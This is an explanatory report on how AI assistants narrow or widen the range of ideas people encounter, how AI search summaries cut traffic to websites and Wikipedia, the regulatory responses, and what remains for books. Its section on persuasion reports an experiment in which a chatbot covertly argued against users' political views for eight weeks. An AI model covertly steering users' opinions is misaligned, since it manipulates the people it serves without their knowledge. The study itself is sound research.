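| average model, with web pages retrieved for it | 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

The range of ideas in models' answers has widened over three years in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the common view that models are stuck with the same few ideas or getting narrower. But the search results were still more diverse than any model's answers, and 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's. Wright and colleagues consider that gap a minimum, because 40 pages are only a small sample of what the web says on most topics.

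Retrieving web pages closed about 30% of the average model's gap with search. Larger models gave less varied answers. The effective number was about 190 lower for large models than for medium-sized ones, and about 220 higher for small models. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims. If so, making models bigger won't make their answers more varied, and the improvement over time must come from other changes in how companies build them.

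The benefit of retrieval was larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China, probably because the researchers searched from the United States and found more varied pages about those countries. They also compared claims from the models' answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. In five, the answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and in none did they reflect the local one significantly more. The questions were in English, so a model might do better if people asked in the local language. But an English speaker who asks about another country's history is likely to get the version already common among English speakers.

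The comparison favors search because hardly anyone reads 40 results. The figure describes what a population could find if its members clicked on many different pages. More variety can also mean more mistakes, and the researchers didn't check whether the claims were true. They used their own simple retrieval system, which commercial assistants may outperform, and left out obscure topics, where models could well be narrowest.

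Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, start from the valid answers that exist and ask how many of them a model gives:

*coverage = valid answers the model gives ÷ all valid answers*

Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. When researchers asked leading models ten times for a proof, they got Euclid's every time. They also asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, and the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Across several professions, ten models together named between 2% and 24% of the people on the corresponding lists.

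Kirsten and colleagues distinguish between accessible diversity, the range of answers users get by asking normally, and latent diversity, the range a researcher can extract by asking repeatedly and ruling out every earlier answer. Ten ordinary requests produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. In the worst case, accessible diversity was a hundredth of latent diversity. Asking for another example in the same conversation worked about as well as ruling out earlier answers, at least for the first ten. Making the models choose words more randomly barely helped. These results make the hypothetical case in which everyone gets the same three explanations more realistic than the one in which each person gets a random three.

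Asking for more answers has limits. In 22% of the repeated requests, the model failed to add a new valid name, usually because it repeated one the researchers had already excluded. Qwen 2.5, an older model, gave invalid names 71% of the time. Users also have to suspect that other answers exist before they ask for them, and a student who has just read a correct proof has little reason to suspect that there is another.

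These coverage figures would be more informative with a human comparison. Many people would also name Einstein, and most of the physicists on Wikipedia's list aren't famous. Kirsten and colleagues agree that the standard answer is often the right one to give. But they worry about cases where people want to explore or learn, and about the effect of millions of people getting the same example. They cite the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who argues that a scientific community that agrees too early may settle on the worse theory.

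### How the range could keep shrinking

A narrow set of answers does limited damage if people can still find other knowledge elsewhere. Some researchers fear a "knowledge collapse", in which the range of knowledge in circulation shrinks for good and each loss makes the next more likely. Two models show how that could happen.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates 25 people who are trying to learn the truth about something. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with widely known ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The simulation repeats these steps:

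1. Each person chooses between a full sample, which can come from anywhere on the curve, a cheaper AI sample, which comes only from the middle, and doing nothing. Peterson compares the choice to reading a whole book or a two-paragraph AI summary.
2. The latest 100 samples together form the public picture of the truth.
3. People earn more if their sample moves the public picture closer to the truth. They use these rewards to update their view of which kind of sample is worth paying for.
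4. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives, takes the public picture for the whole truth and searches only within it.

Peterson measures how far the public picture is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they cost 20% less, and 0.40 if they cost half as much.

That result depends on strong assumptions. In the default version, AI samples leave out roughly two-fifths of the curve. If they leave out only the most extreme ideas, discounted AI does very little harm. The result also requires people to be slow to notice that rare knowledge has become more valuable, because when they notice quickly, enough of them go back to full samples to make up for a large discount. Without new generations, the tails get thinner once and then stop shrinking.

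The first assumption is becoming less realistic, since Wright and colleagues found that models' answers now cover a wider range. Libraries also weaken the last assumption, because a new generation that wants to look beyond common knowledge can still open old books. Peterson replies that archived information can still be useless if everyone thinks it isn't worth the trouble of looking up. Many library books were already neglected in this way before AI.

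*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a similar outcome, but there it happens because people stop making the effort to learn. The paper assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone who reads up on investing learns how bonds work and how much risk she can bear. Some of what she learns reaches other people, perhaps through conversation or a forum post, and adds to a shared stock of knowledge. But she studies for her own benefit, so if an AI system recommends an investment based on her finances, she will study less and add less to that stock.

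The stock also loses value as the world changes, so it needs constant topping up:

*1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (current stock + new contributions) + rate of change in the world*

Suppose the stock is 4, people contribute 1 in each period and the rate of change is 0.05. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the stock stays at 4. If AI advice halves contributions, 1/4.5 + 0.05 = 0.272, and the stock drops to about 3.7. If contributions then stayed at half their old level, the stock would settle at about 2.9. In the model, contributions fall further because people with less general understanding get less out of studying their own situation, and so study less.

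Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people's effort to learn falls when the reward for learning falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it is above 4, a society whose stock falls below a tipping point loses its general knowledge completely, and AI advice that is accurate enough causes this whatever the starting point. An elasticity of 4 is a very strong reaction, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

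*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises Acemoglu and colleagues for not measuring the elasticity. It treats the erosion of shared knowledge as a real risk but argues that collapse would happen only under certain conditions. It also objects to their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension and accept that AI can produce real novelty where a program can check the result, as in formal mathematics. With a steady supply of such knowledge, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

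Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical and their generations never overlap. Real communities include older people who learned before assistants existed, and people who enjoy learning. Someone who studies birds for pleasure won't stop because an app can identify birds. Such people could keep the stock above the tipping point even if most others stopped learning.

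The model also fits some contributors better than others. It assumes that people get nothing for adding to public knowledge, which is nearly true of someone who explains a software bug on a forum. It is much less true of book authors, who earn money and a reputation from their writing, though both will shrink if assistants take away their readers.

Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that link ChatGPT to lower activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and to less reading and writing of the Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can best replace. But a programmer who asks ChatGPT a question that the forum has already answered takes nothing away from public knowledge. The decline matters only to the extent that new questions go unanswered in public, and nobody has shown that a society's general knowledge has fallen as a result.

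Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the paper, describes the drastic policy that follows from the model. AI that gives personal advice would be temporarily banned, and its accuracy would then be permanently capped. *Cognitive Commons* calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions. Patients seem unlikely to accept worse medical advice so that other people will keep studying medicine. Both sides agree on the milder remedy of supporting the institutions that collect and check what people know. In the model, better sharing of human knowledge always makes people better off and collapse less likely.

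### One model or many

Both models treat AI as a single system. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different systems would degrade less. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, so that each copy learned from different passages. The copies then wrote new text, which was pooled, shuffled and divided among them as training material for the next round. The researchers repeated this ten times, measuring after each round how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text.

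The single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly as it learned from its own output. The group of 16 began badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average, and the best group size grew with the number of rounds. The single model declined more when it was larger or had more data. Hodel and West also tried replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with fresh human text, and adding more randomness. Both helped, but less than using several models.

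This suggests that competition between differently trained assistants would slow a collapse. But the test models had 125 to 350 million adjustable weights, and today's leading models probably have trillions. Predicting Wikipedia text is also a rough measure of the range of ideas in circulation. The result applies to models that learn from one another, while people also learn from many other sources. Competing assistants may also be more alike than the number of brands suggests, since companies train their models on much of the same web. Still, Kirsten and colleagues found that different models prefer different examples, so someone who uses two assistants will probably see a little more than someone who uses one.

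Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical conclusion in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They compare a single global system that gathers and passes on people's beliefs with local systems that each learn from nearby people or about one subject. Local systems reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

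Searching the web doesn't fully prevent assistants from reusing their own output. Retrieved pages widened models' answers in Wright and colleagues' test, but the pages have to contain something the model wouldn't have said without them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a web on which the retrieved pages are the model's own earlier answers, and finds that the model's responses narrow. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films of all time and writes an article around it, the article adds the model's choices to the web, and software that detects machine-written text wouldn't flag it.

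### Bestsellers and search rankings

The best reply to this argument is that people concentrated their attention long before assistants existed. Readers rarely spread themselves as evenly across books as in the invented example. Suppose one of the ten books attracts 600 of the 1,000 readers, while the other nine share the remaining 400. The effective number is then 2.6, and each reader still knows only one explanation. An assistant that taught everyone the same three explanations would leave each reader knowing more and raise the effective number slightly, to 3. The assistant gives a higher effective number whenever one book attracts more than about 56% of the readers and the rest are evenly spread.

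Search rankings have a similar effect. *RAG Collapse* points out that writers who all rely on Google's top results end up covering the same material. If the 1,000 people in the example each opened one of the top three results, they would learn only three explanations between them. Peterson describes the same tendency in recommendation systems. The internet gave people access to rare books and music that shops didn't stock, but many recommendation systems push popular items even to users who want something else.

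An assistant's effect on the range of what people learn depends on what it replaces. It probably widens the range for someone who would have read one popular page, and narrows it for a group of students who would each have borrowed a different library book. The book market as a whole is less concentrated than the bestseller lists suggest. Even *The Let Them Theory* accounted for less than 0.4% of the printed books sold in the United States in 2025. One title can still dominate a single subject.

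People who use bestseller lists or search rankings can still see other choices, such as the other books on the shelf or the results further down the page. An assistant that explains the fall of an empire in three paragraphs gives no sign of how many explanations it left out, unless the user asks or the company designs it to mention them.

### Who decides what the answer contains

A few companies decide how assistants choose and phrase their answers, while books come from thousands of publishers, about 1,400 of which report their revenue to the American trade association. Some publishers are very large too, but an author rejected by one can try another or self-publish, and readers can still buy the book. When an AI company changes its model, the answers that hundreds of millions of people get may change the next day. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that if a handful of models distribute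 most knowledge, the power to decide which ideas spread returns to a few dominant institutions, many of them private.

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the same sum of squared shares that gives the effective number of explanations. If three assistants answered 60%, 25% and 15% of all questions, the effective number of assistants would be 2.2. One large company could still offer varied answers, just as one library can hold books that contradict each other, but users would depend on it to keep doing so.

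How much this power matters depends partly on whether assistants can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary members of the public and elite competitive debaters. The study also compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers, who shifted them by 6.9, and it was roughly three times as effective at raising real donations. People rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including the use of information.

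In that study, persuasion was the purpose of the conversation. An assistant that people use for everyday questions would have to persuade them more discreetly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that, for eight weeks, quietly argued against its users' opinions about a universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. That is about as much as campaign advertisements change voters' opinions of candidates, and the effect didn't clearly grow over time. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions about ten times as far.

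These results make a secret campaign by an AI company look less dangerous than many people fear, at least on a political question people have already thought about. A small shift could still decide a close election if it reached everybody. The experiment also tested arguments, whereas a narrow answer influences people by leaving things out. Someone who has never heard of the other seven explanations for the fall of an empire has no opinion for the assistant to overcome. Nobody has tested the effect of months of such omissions.

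The European Union began to regulate this power in August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing. It faces fines of up to 6% of its global revenue if it doesn't comply.

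Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the law names media pluralism as one of these risks. They conclude that OpenAI should have to examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers. Independent auditors will check the company's work, and approved researchers can request its data. AlgorithmWatch is already using that right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism. Such data could show how much overlap there is between the answers different people receive, which the studies by Wright and Kirsten could only estimate by questioning the models.

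The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine may cover only part of what ChatGPT does. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says that a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the new duties, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The alternative was to designate ChatGPT as a platform, like a social network. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post, so applying it would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content.

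Vermeulen and Lemoine think the duties might still apply to the chat function, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems". If the duties don't apply, the law will cover answers that draw on a web search but leave out many that ChatGPT gives from memory. Answers from memory had the narrowest range in Wright and colleagues' tests.

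## What happens to websites when assistants answer from them?

The web pages that assistants draw on exist because somebody paid for them or gave up time to write them. For much of the web's history, an unwritten bargain with search engines helped fund that work. Search engines copied a site's pages and showed extracts without paying, and in return they sent visitors to the site, which could show them advertisements, sell them subscriptions or ask them for donations.

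Search engines did very well out of this. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) puts US search advertising revenue at $102.9 billion in 2024. Publishers often complained about the terms, but they gained too. The paper summarises research on Google News, which lists headlines with links to the articles, and reports that Spanish publishers got fewer visitors when the service was unavailable in Spain.

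Unlike a headline, an AI Overview may answer a reader's question without the article. Google then keeps the visitor, and the site that supplied the facts may get nothing. Similarly, only about one in twenty desktop ChatGPT sessions leads to an outside website.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured what the overviews cost websites by taking them away. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and had them install an extension to the Chrome browser. For two weeks in January and February 2026, the extension recorded each person's searches and clicks. It also changed what some people saw, depending on a random draw:

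- 396 people saw Google as usual, with AI Overviews.
- 374 people saw Google without them. The extension deleted each overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people got AI Mode in place of the usual results page.

More than 95% of people who kept the usual results page, with or without overviews, noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have clicked more or less to please the researchers.

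Google had an overview available for about 42% of searches. The extension identified these searches even when it hid the overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare those where the overview was shown with those where it was hidden.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches with an overview to show** | | |
| clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| searches with no click to a website | 72% | 54% |
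| **Other searches** | | |
| clicks to websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| searches with no click to a website | 50% | 47% |

On the affected searches, overviews cut clicks to websites by 38%. On the other searches, where there was no overview for the extension to hide, the small difference in clicks could be due to chance. Even with the overviews hidden, more than half of the affected searches ended without a visit to any website.

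The loss came almost entirely from searches where the overview was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time. There, the top-ranked ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the overview was hidden, so the sites that had been getting the most clicks from search lost the most. Overviews lower on the page had no effect. But Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of questions, so moving them all down wouldn't necessarily restore the clicks.

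People clicked on ads at the same rate in both groups, about once in 50 affected searches. These clicks are too rare for the experiment to detect a small change, but there was no sign that Google lost income when fewer people visited websites.

People who saw overviews clicked through to websites less often in total, even though they may have searched more. Over two weeks, they made about 98 searches, five more than people who didn't see overviews, and the margin of error allows for a real increase of up to about 20. Across all those searches, they clicked through to websites about 51 times, compared with about 60 times for people without overviews.

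Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving people's experience. Their survey is good evidence that few people would miss the overviews badly, but weaker evidence that overviews are useless, because a five-point scale could easily fail to register a few seconds saved on each of 40 searches.

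The evidence on AI Mode is weaker because many people in that group removed the extension or installed another one to bypass it. Across all searches, those who stayed clicked through to websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which if anything makes AI Mode look better for websites than it is. The people who stayed rated their experience at only about 3 out of 5, and those who left presumably liked it less.

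Everyone in the experiment used Chrome on a desktop computer and browsed fairly often. An overview takes up more of the screen on a phone, so the loss could be larger there.

### The clicks that Google reports

Google gives a more cheerful account in its June 2026 blog post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. It says people are more satisfied with its AI features and search more often because of them. It describes AI Overviews, with more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, with more than a billion, as ways to find websites. It has added more links inside the answers and previews of the linked sites, and it lets people choose sources they want to see more often.

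Until recently, site owners couldn't check how many visitors those links brought. On December 1, 2026, Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reported that Google had added clicks to the figures it gives them. Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features have a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked several sites and found that this wasn't true of most of them. All had appeared more often in AI answers in search than in an earlier period, but the click-through rate had fallen on most. He adds that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web.

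Even if Google's claim holds for half of all sites, it doesn't show that those sites gained visitors. Suppose a site usually gets 2 clicks for every 100 times it appears in search, and 3 per 100 from AI Overviews. If the same searches brought it 6 clicks per 100 before Google added the overviews, it has lost half its visitors from those searches. Detecting such a loss requires comparing searches with and without overviews, as Agarwal and Sen did.

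### What the loss does to a site's income

Imagine a website about household repairs that gets a million visits a month from search. Each visit earns 2 cents from advertising, which makes $20,000. Writers, editors and servers cost $15,000. If the site loses clicks at the rate Agarwal and Sen found, its income depends on how many of its searches show an overview:

*income = $20,000 × (share of searches without an overview + share with one × 0.38 ÷ 0.61)*

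| Searches with an AI Overview | Visits | Income | Income minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 42% | 842,000 | $16,800 | $1,800 |
| about two-thirds | 750,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| all | 623,000 | $12,500 | −$2,500 |

If every search showed an overview, the site would lose money and eventually close. If 42% of searches do, and they are spread evenly across its pages, the site survives but loses about 16% of its visits and, because its costs don't change, 64% of its surplus. Its owner might keep it open but stop paying for new articles, which wouldn't show up in a count of closed websites.

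A site like this may be close to the break-even point of two-thirds. Agarwal and Sen mention another team that found overviews on 67% of a set of queries it had compiled itself. Repair questions are the sort an overview can answer. If the site also ranks first for most of them, it could lose nearly half its clicks on the affected searches instead of 38%.

Other sites are better protected. A newspaper with loyal subscribers depends less on search, and people still visit a shop's website to buy things. The sites most at risk depend on advertising and answer questions that have short answers. If many of them close, assistants will have fewer pages to draw on, which is one way the knowledge collapse that Peterson and others fear could start.

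### Wikipedia

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so it loses no income directly when people stop visiting. But it depends on search for 70% to 80% of its visitors, by industry estimates. It is also one of the sources that AI summaries cite most, so the summaries might have sent it more readers.

Google introduced AI Overviews to all its American users in May 2024, months before they reached Germany or France. To see how this affected websites, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024.

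| Average search visits per article per month | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles lost 15.7% of their visits. German articles lost 10.8% without AI Overviews, so most of the English decline can't be due to them. English articles ended up with about 5.5% fewer visits than they would have had if they had followed the German ones (they kept 84.3% of their visits and German articles kept 89.2%, a ratio of about 0.945). A comparison with French articles gives a loss of 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

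That is far less than the 38% in the experiment, partly because the 38% applies only to searches that showed an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. Their actual fall was probably smaller, since Google brought overviews to other countries later in 2024.

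Agarwal and Sen object that this method can't rule out some other change that affected English readers at the same time. For example, Americans could have taken up ChatGPT faster than Germans that year. The English and German figures moved closely together until May 2024, so any such change would have had to start at about the same time as the overviews. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google also disputes using referrals as a measure.

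According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported a larger figure in October 2025, with people viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation blamed chatbots and AI search summaries, but the figure covers all visits, so it also includes any other reason people had for visiting less. Meanwhile bots, including AI companies' crawlers, viewed more than 88 billion Wikipedia pages in 2025.

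Wikimedia's main worry is that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The evidence for this is still thin. The articles that ChatGPT can best replace lost readers after its launch, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report weaker evidence that people edited them less. It is plausible that editing would fall less than reading, because someone who only wants to look up a date was never very likely to become an editor. But most editors presumably began as readers, so a shortage could take years to appear.

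### Stack Overflow and Reddit

On the programming forum Stack Overflow, readers and contributors are much harder to separate, because somebody has to ask a question in public before anybody can answer it. Each exchange then becomes a page that later programmers can find. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead leaves no such page. Research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found that activity on the forum, including new questions, fell after ChatGPT's launch.

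Stack Overflow's losses therefore began with chatbots, well before AI Overviews, and search engines couldn't have prevented them by sending more visitors. Paying the site for its archive wouldn't bring the questions back either. AI companies still have the old answers but get fewer new ones about software that programmers are just starting to use.

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, shows that AI answers can also help a site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues finding that AI Overviews led to more comments and more commenters on Reddit. They suggest that this is because Reddit rarely ranks near the top of ordinary results but is among the sources that overviews cite most, after a deal to share its data with Google. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had little visibility to gain. Agarwal and Sen note that Reddit shareholders have still sued the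 company over concerns that the overviews are taking its traffic.

### Licences and limits on crawlers

If websites can no longer fund their content from visits, AI companies could pay for it directly. Wikimedia now charges companies such as Google and Meta, which heavily use its 65 million articles, and slows some of the programs that copy its pages, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026).

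Licences suit organisations that AI companies can't easily do without. The repair site would need $2,500 a month to stay open if every search showed an overview, and $7,500 to be as well off as before. Google has little reason to negotiate with it when many other sites explain how to fix a tap. In France, after a July ruling against Meta, a press trade association has asked the competition authority to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). A general duty to pay would help small publishers more than private deals do, but someone would have to decide how much each page is worth.

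Site owners can also refuse access. A site that blocks a chatbot company's crawler loses few visitors, because chatbots send so few. Google is much harder to refuse, since a site that blocks its search crawler risks disappearing from the search results too. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* lists the narrower controls the company already offered. One of them, Google-Extended, lets a site manage whether Google trains its Gemini models on its pages. Others restrict the extracts that Google shows, including in AI Overviews, but a site that uses them gives up some of the preview text that leads people to click on its ordinary listing.

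### Opting out of Google's AI answers

The UK has gone furthest in separating AI answers from ordinary search. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had already given Google "strategic market status", which lets it set rules for a very powerful company without proving that the company broke the law. It had also found that news publishers lost traffic after Google introduced AI Overviews, according to Fortune (2026). On June 3, 2026, it ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of the fine-tuning of AI models. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also makes Google credit publishers accurately, with clear links, and give them detailed figures on how people use their content in AI answers. Google has until early March 2027 to comply in full.

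The same day, Google announced a switch that lets site owners opt out of AI Overviews. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* that it became available worldwide on August 31. Google includes every site in AI Overviews by default (PPC Land, *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*). It promises not to lower the ordinary ranking of sites that opt out, and a later CMA order requires it to rank results fairly, including in AI Overviews.

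Few publishers seem to have used the switch. A single switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Google's news feed, Discover, so a publisher can't leave one and stay in another. Google argued during the CMA's consultation that new controls mustn't make search fragmented or confusing. The order will also bring controls for individual pages, which Abu-Fadel says should arrive by March 3, 2027. Those would let a publisher withdraw its recipes, for example, and leave its news in.

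Publishers also didn't know how many clicks they would lose by opting out of Google's AI features. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, because Google hadn't yet told them how many clicks those features sent. One site that opted out had been getting an estimated 21% of its clicks from the AI features, though it may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings by opting out (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*).

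The repair site can use that figure to decide whether to opt out. With overviews on 42% of its searches, it gets 842,000 visits. If 21% of those come through links in AI answers, it would lose about 177,000 visits by opting out, and its income would fall to $13,300, below its costs. It would have to win back nearly half of the lost visits through its ordinary listings to break even. That seems unlikely, because the overview would still be at the top of the page, written from other sites' content.

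Websites gained in the experiment because it removed overviews from the page altogether, which no single publisher can do. Publishers would have more power if many left overviews together, since Google would then have less to build its answers from. The CMA hopes the right to leave will put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate payment. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google is trying to send publishers just enough visitors that they stay without a better deal.

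The European Commission is still deciding whether an opt-out is enough. It opened an investigation into Google in December 2025, and in July 2026 it asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out and why, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Google launched AI Overviews in France that month. On October 29, five French publishers' groups announced a complaint to the Commission. The groups say that Google uses their members' work for answers that replace visits to their sites, and gives them no effective control. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026). The Commission can impose binding changes on Google or fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but fines go into the EU budget, not to the websites that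 lost visitors.

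## What would books be for if assistants answered most questions?

Book authors depend less on clicks than websites do, because they earn money when somebody buys a copy. They lose a sale to an assistant only if it makes the book seem unnecessary, which depends on what the buyer wanted the book for.

### What is left of the four jobs

Greg Wilson, who writes books about software, spent a weekend with a guide to Polars, a programming library for analysing tables of data. In Third Bit's *No More Encyclopedias*, he calls the guide well written but doubts that he will ever look at it again, because its tables summarise documentation that is a click away and its short code examples solve somebody else's problem. An assistant can write and explain code for the reader's own problem, such as finding the three largest annual drops in overdose deaths in a particular dataset.

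Assistants are unusually well suited to programming, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Wilson sometimes needed several tries to get a useful answer from Claude, and occasionally never got one, but he could tell whether an answer worked. A nurse looking up a drug dose can't test the answer that way, and needs a figure that a named editor has checked. Publishers of drug handbooks will probably keep some customers, though many of those customers may be companies that want a reliable database for their assistants to search.

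Wilson thinks a technical book for teaching should now give readers the mental model they need to write a good prompt and to recognise and adapt a useful answer. Someone who has never heard of a cache, a store of recently used data that saves a program from fetching it again, won't think to ask whether one would speed up a slow website. An assistant might suggest one anyway, but people who know roughly what exists can ask much better questions. The experiments on learning also give some support for keeping a text, since assistants helped more when students had one too.

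But the people who need such a book may not read it to the end. Wilson thinks that language models are making readers less patient with long technical prose, as Stack Overflow and search engines did before them. He now struggles to read more than a few pages at a time, even when the subject fascinates him, and he expects to finish two of his own projects only if he solves this problem. His account is one reader's and includes no figures, but it suggests that technical books should get shorter. If 250 of a guide's 400 pages are tables and sample code, the remaining 150 could serve the purpose he describes.

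Books that make long arguments are harder to replace, but their readers may buy fewer related books. The economist Tyler Cowen, interviewed on the podcast *How I Write*, describes how he prepares to talk to a historian of Richard II and Henry V. He would once have ordered 20 to 30 books about those kings, but now he orders two or three and uses AI as his secondary literature.

Serious nonfiction depends on buyers like Cowen. Suppose a scholarly history sells 500 copies, and 200 of its buyers cut their book purchases by nine-tenths, as he did. The book would lose about 180 sales, and a press that needs to sell 400 copies to break even would turn down the next book like it.

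Cowen suspects that he may be writing his last book, according to notes on his talks by Lines of Defence. He thinks writers must now publish much more often to stay relevant, which is hard for those who work slowly. Irrational Exuberance's *What is the competitive advantage of authors in the age of LLMs* is by an engineer who spent 19 months on a book about engineering strategy and wondered what long-form authors are for when models stand between them and so many readers. Cowen expects books that draw on personal experience or interviews to keep their value. For example, a model can't learn what a retired miner remembers about a strike until somebody asks him and publishes the answer.

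Novels are in little danger from assistants, but novelists face a different competitor, the machine-written novel.

Assistants contribute least to the fixed public record, which people who relied on them would need more than ever. But few people will buy a careful history of a county's drainage boards just to make sure that it exists. Universities, libraries and scholarly societies already subsidise much of this work, and they would have to pay for more of it if ordinary readers stopped buying such books.

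### Books that answer questions

Books could also reply to their readers, which is the main advantage assistants have over them. In 2023 Peter Wang, who runs the software company Anaconda, predicted that people would publish "thunks", nuggets of thought that readers can interact with, in place of books, according to The Week's *From 'thunks' to mixed reality, the future of books is interactive*. Software could generate a thunk's text to suit what each reader already knows, though people could still read it straight through.

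Someone who knows calculus and someone who doesn't would each get a version of the same economics book that they could follow. But as with assistants' answers, they would have no common text, and each could quote sentences that the other, and perhaps even the author, had never seen.

Cowen avoided this problem in *GOAT*, his 2023 book about who was the greatest economist of all time. He put the full text online for free, with a chatbot that readers could ask for summaries or explanations, so everyone had the same text but could have their own conversation about it. But he gave the book away and has a professor's salary, so his experiment couldn't show whether authors could earn a living this way. Readers can now also give an assistant the text of almost any electronic book and ask it questions, which leaves publishers with less to sell.

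Amazon has since added a similar feature to books that other people wrote. "Ask This Book" lets Kindle readers ask questions about the book they are reading. It has been available since December 11, 2025 on certain devices and in the Kindle app for iPhones, and Amazon didn't ask authors or publishers for permission, according to the Authors Guild, the main American organisation of professional writers.

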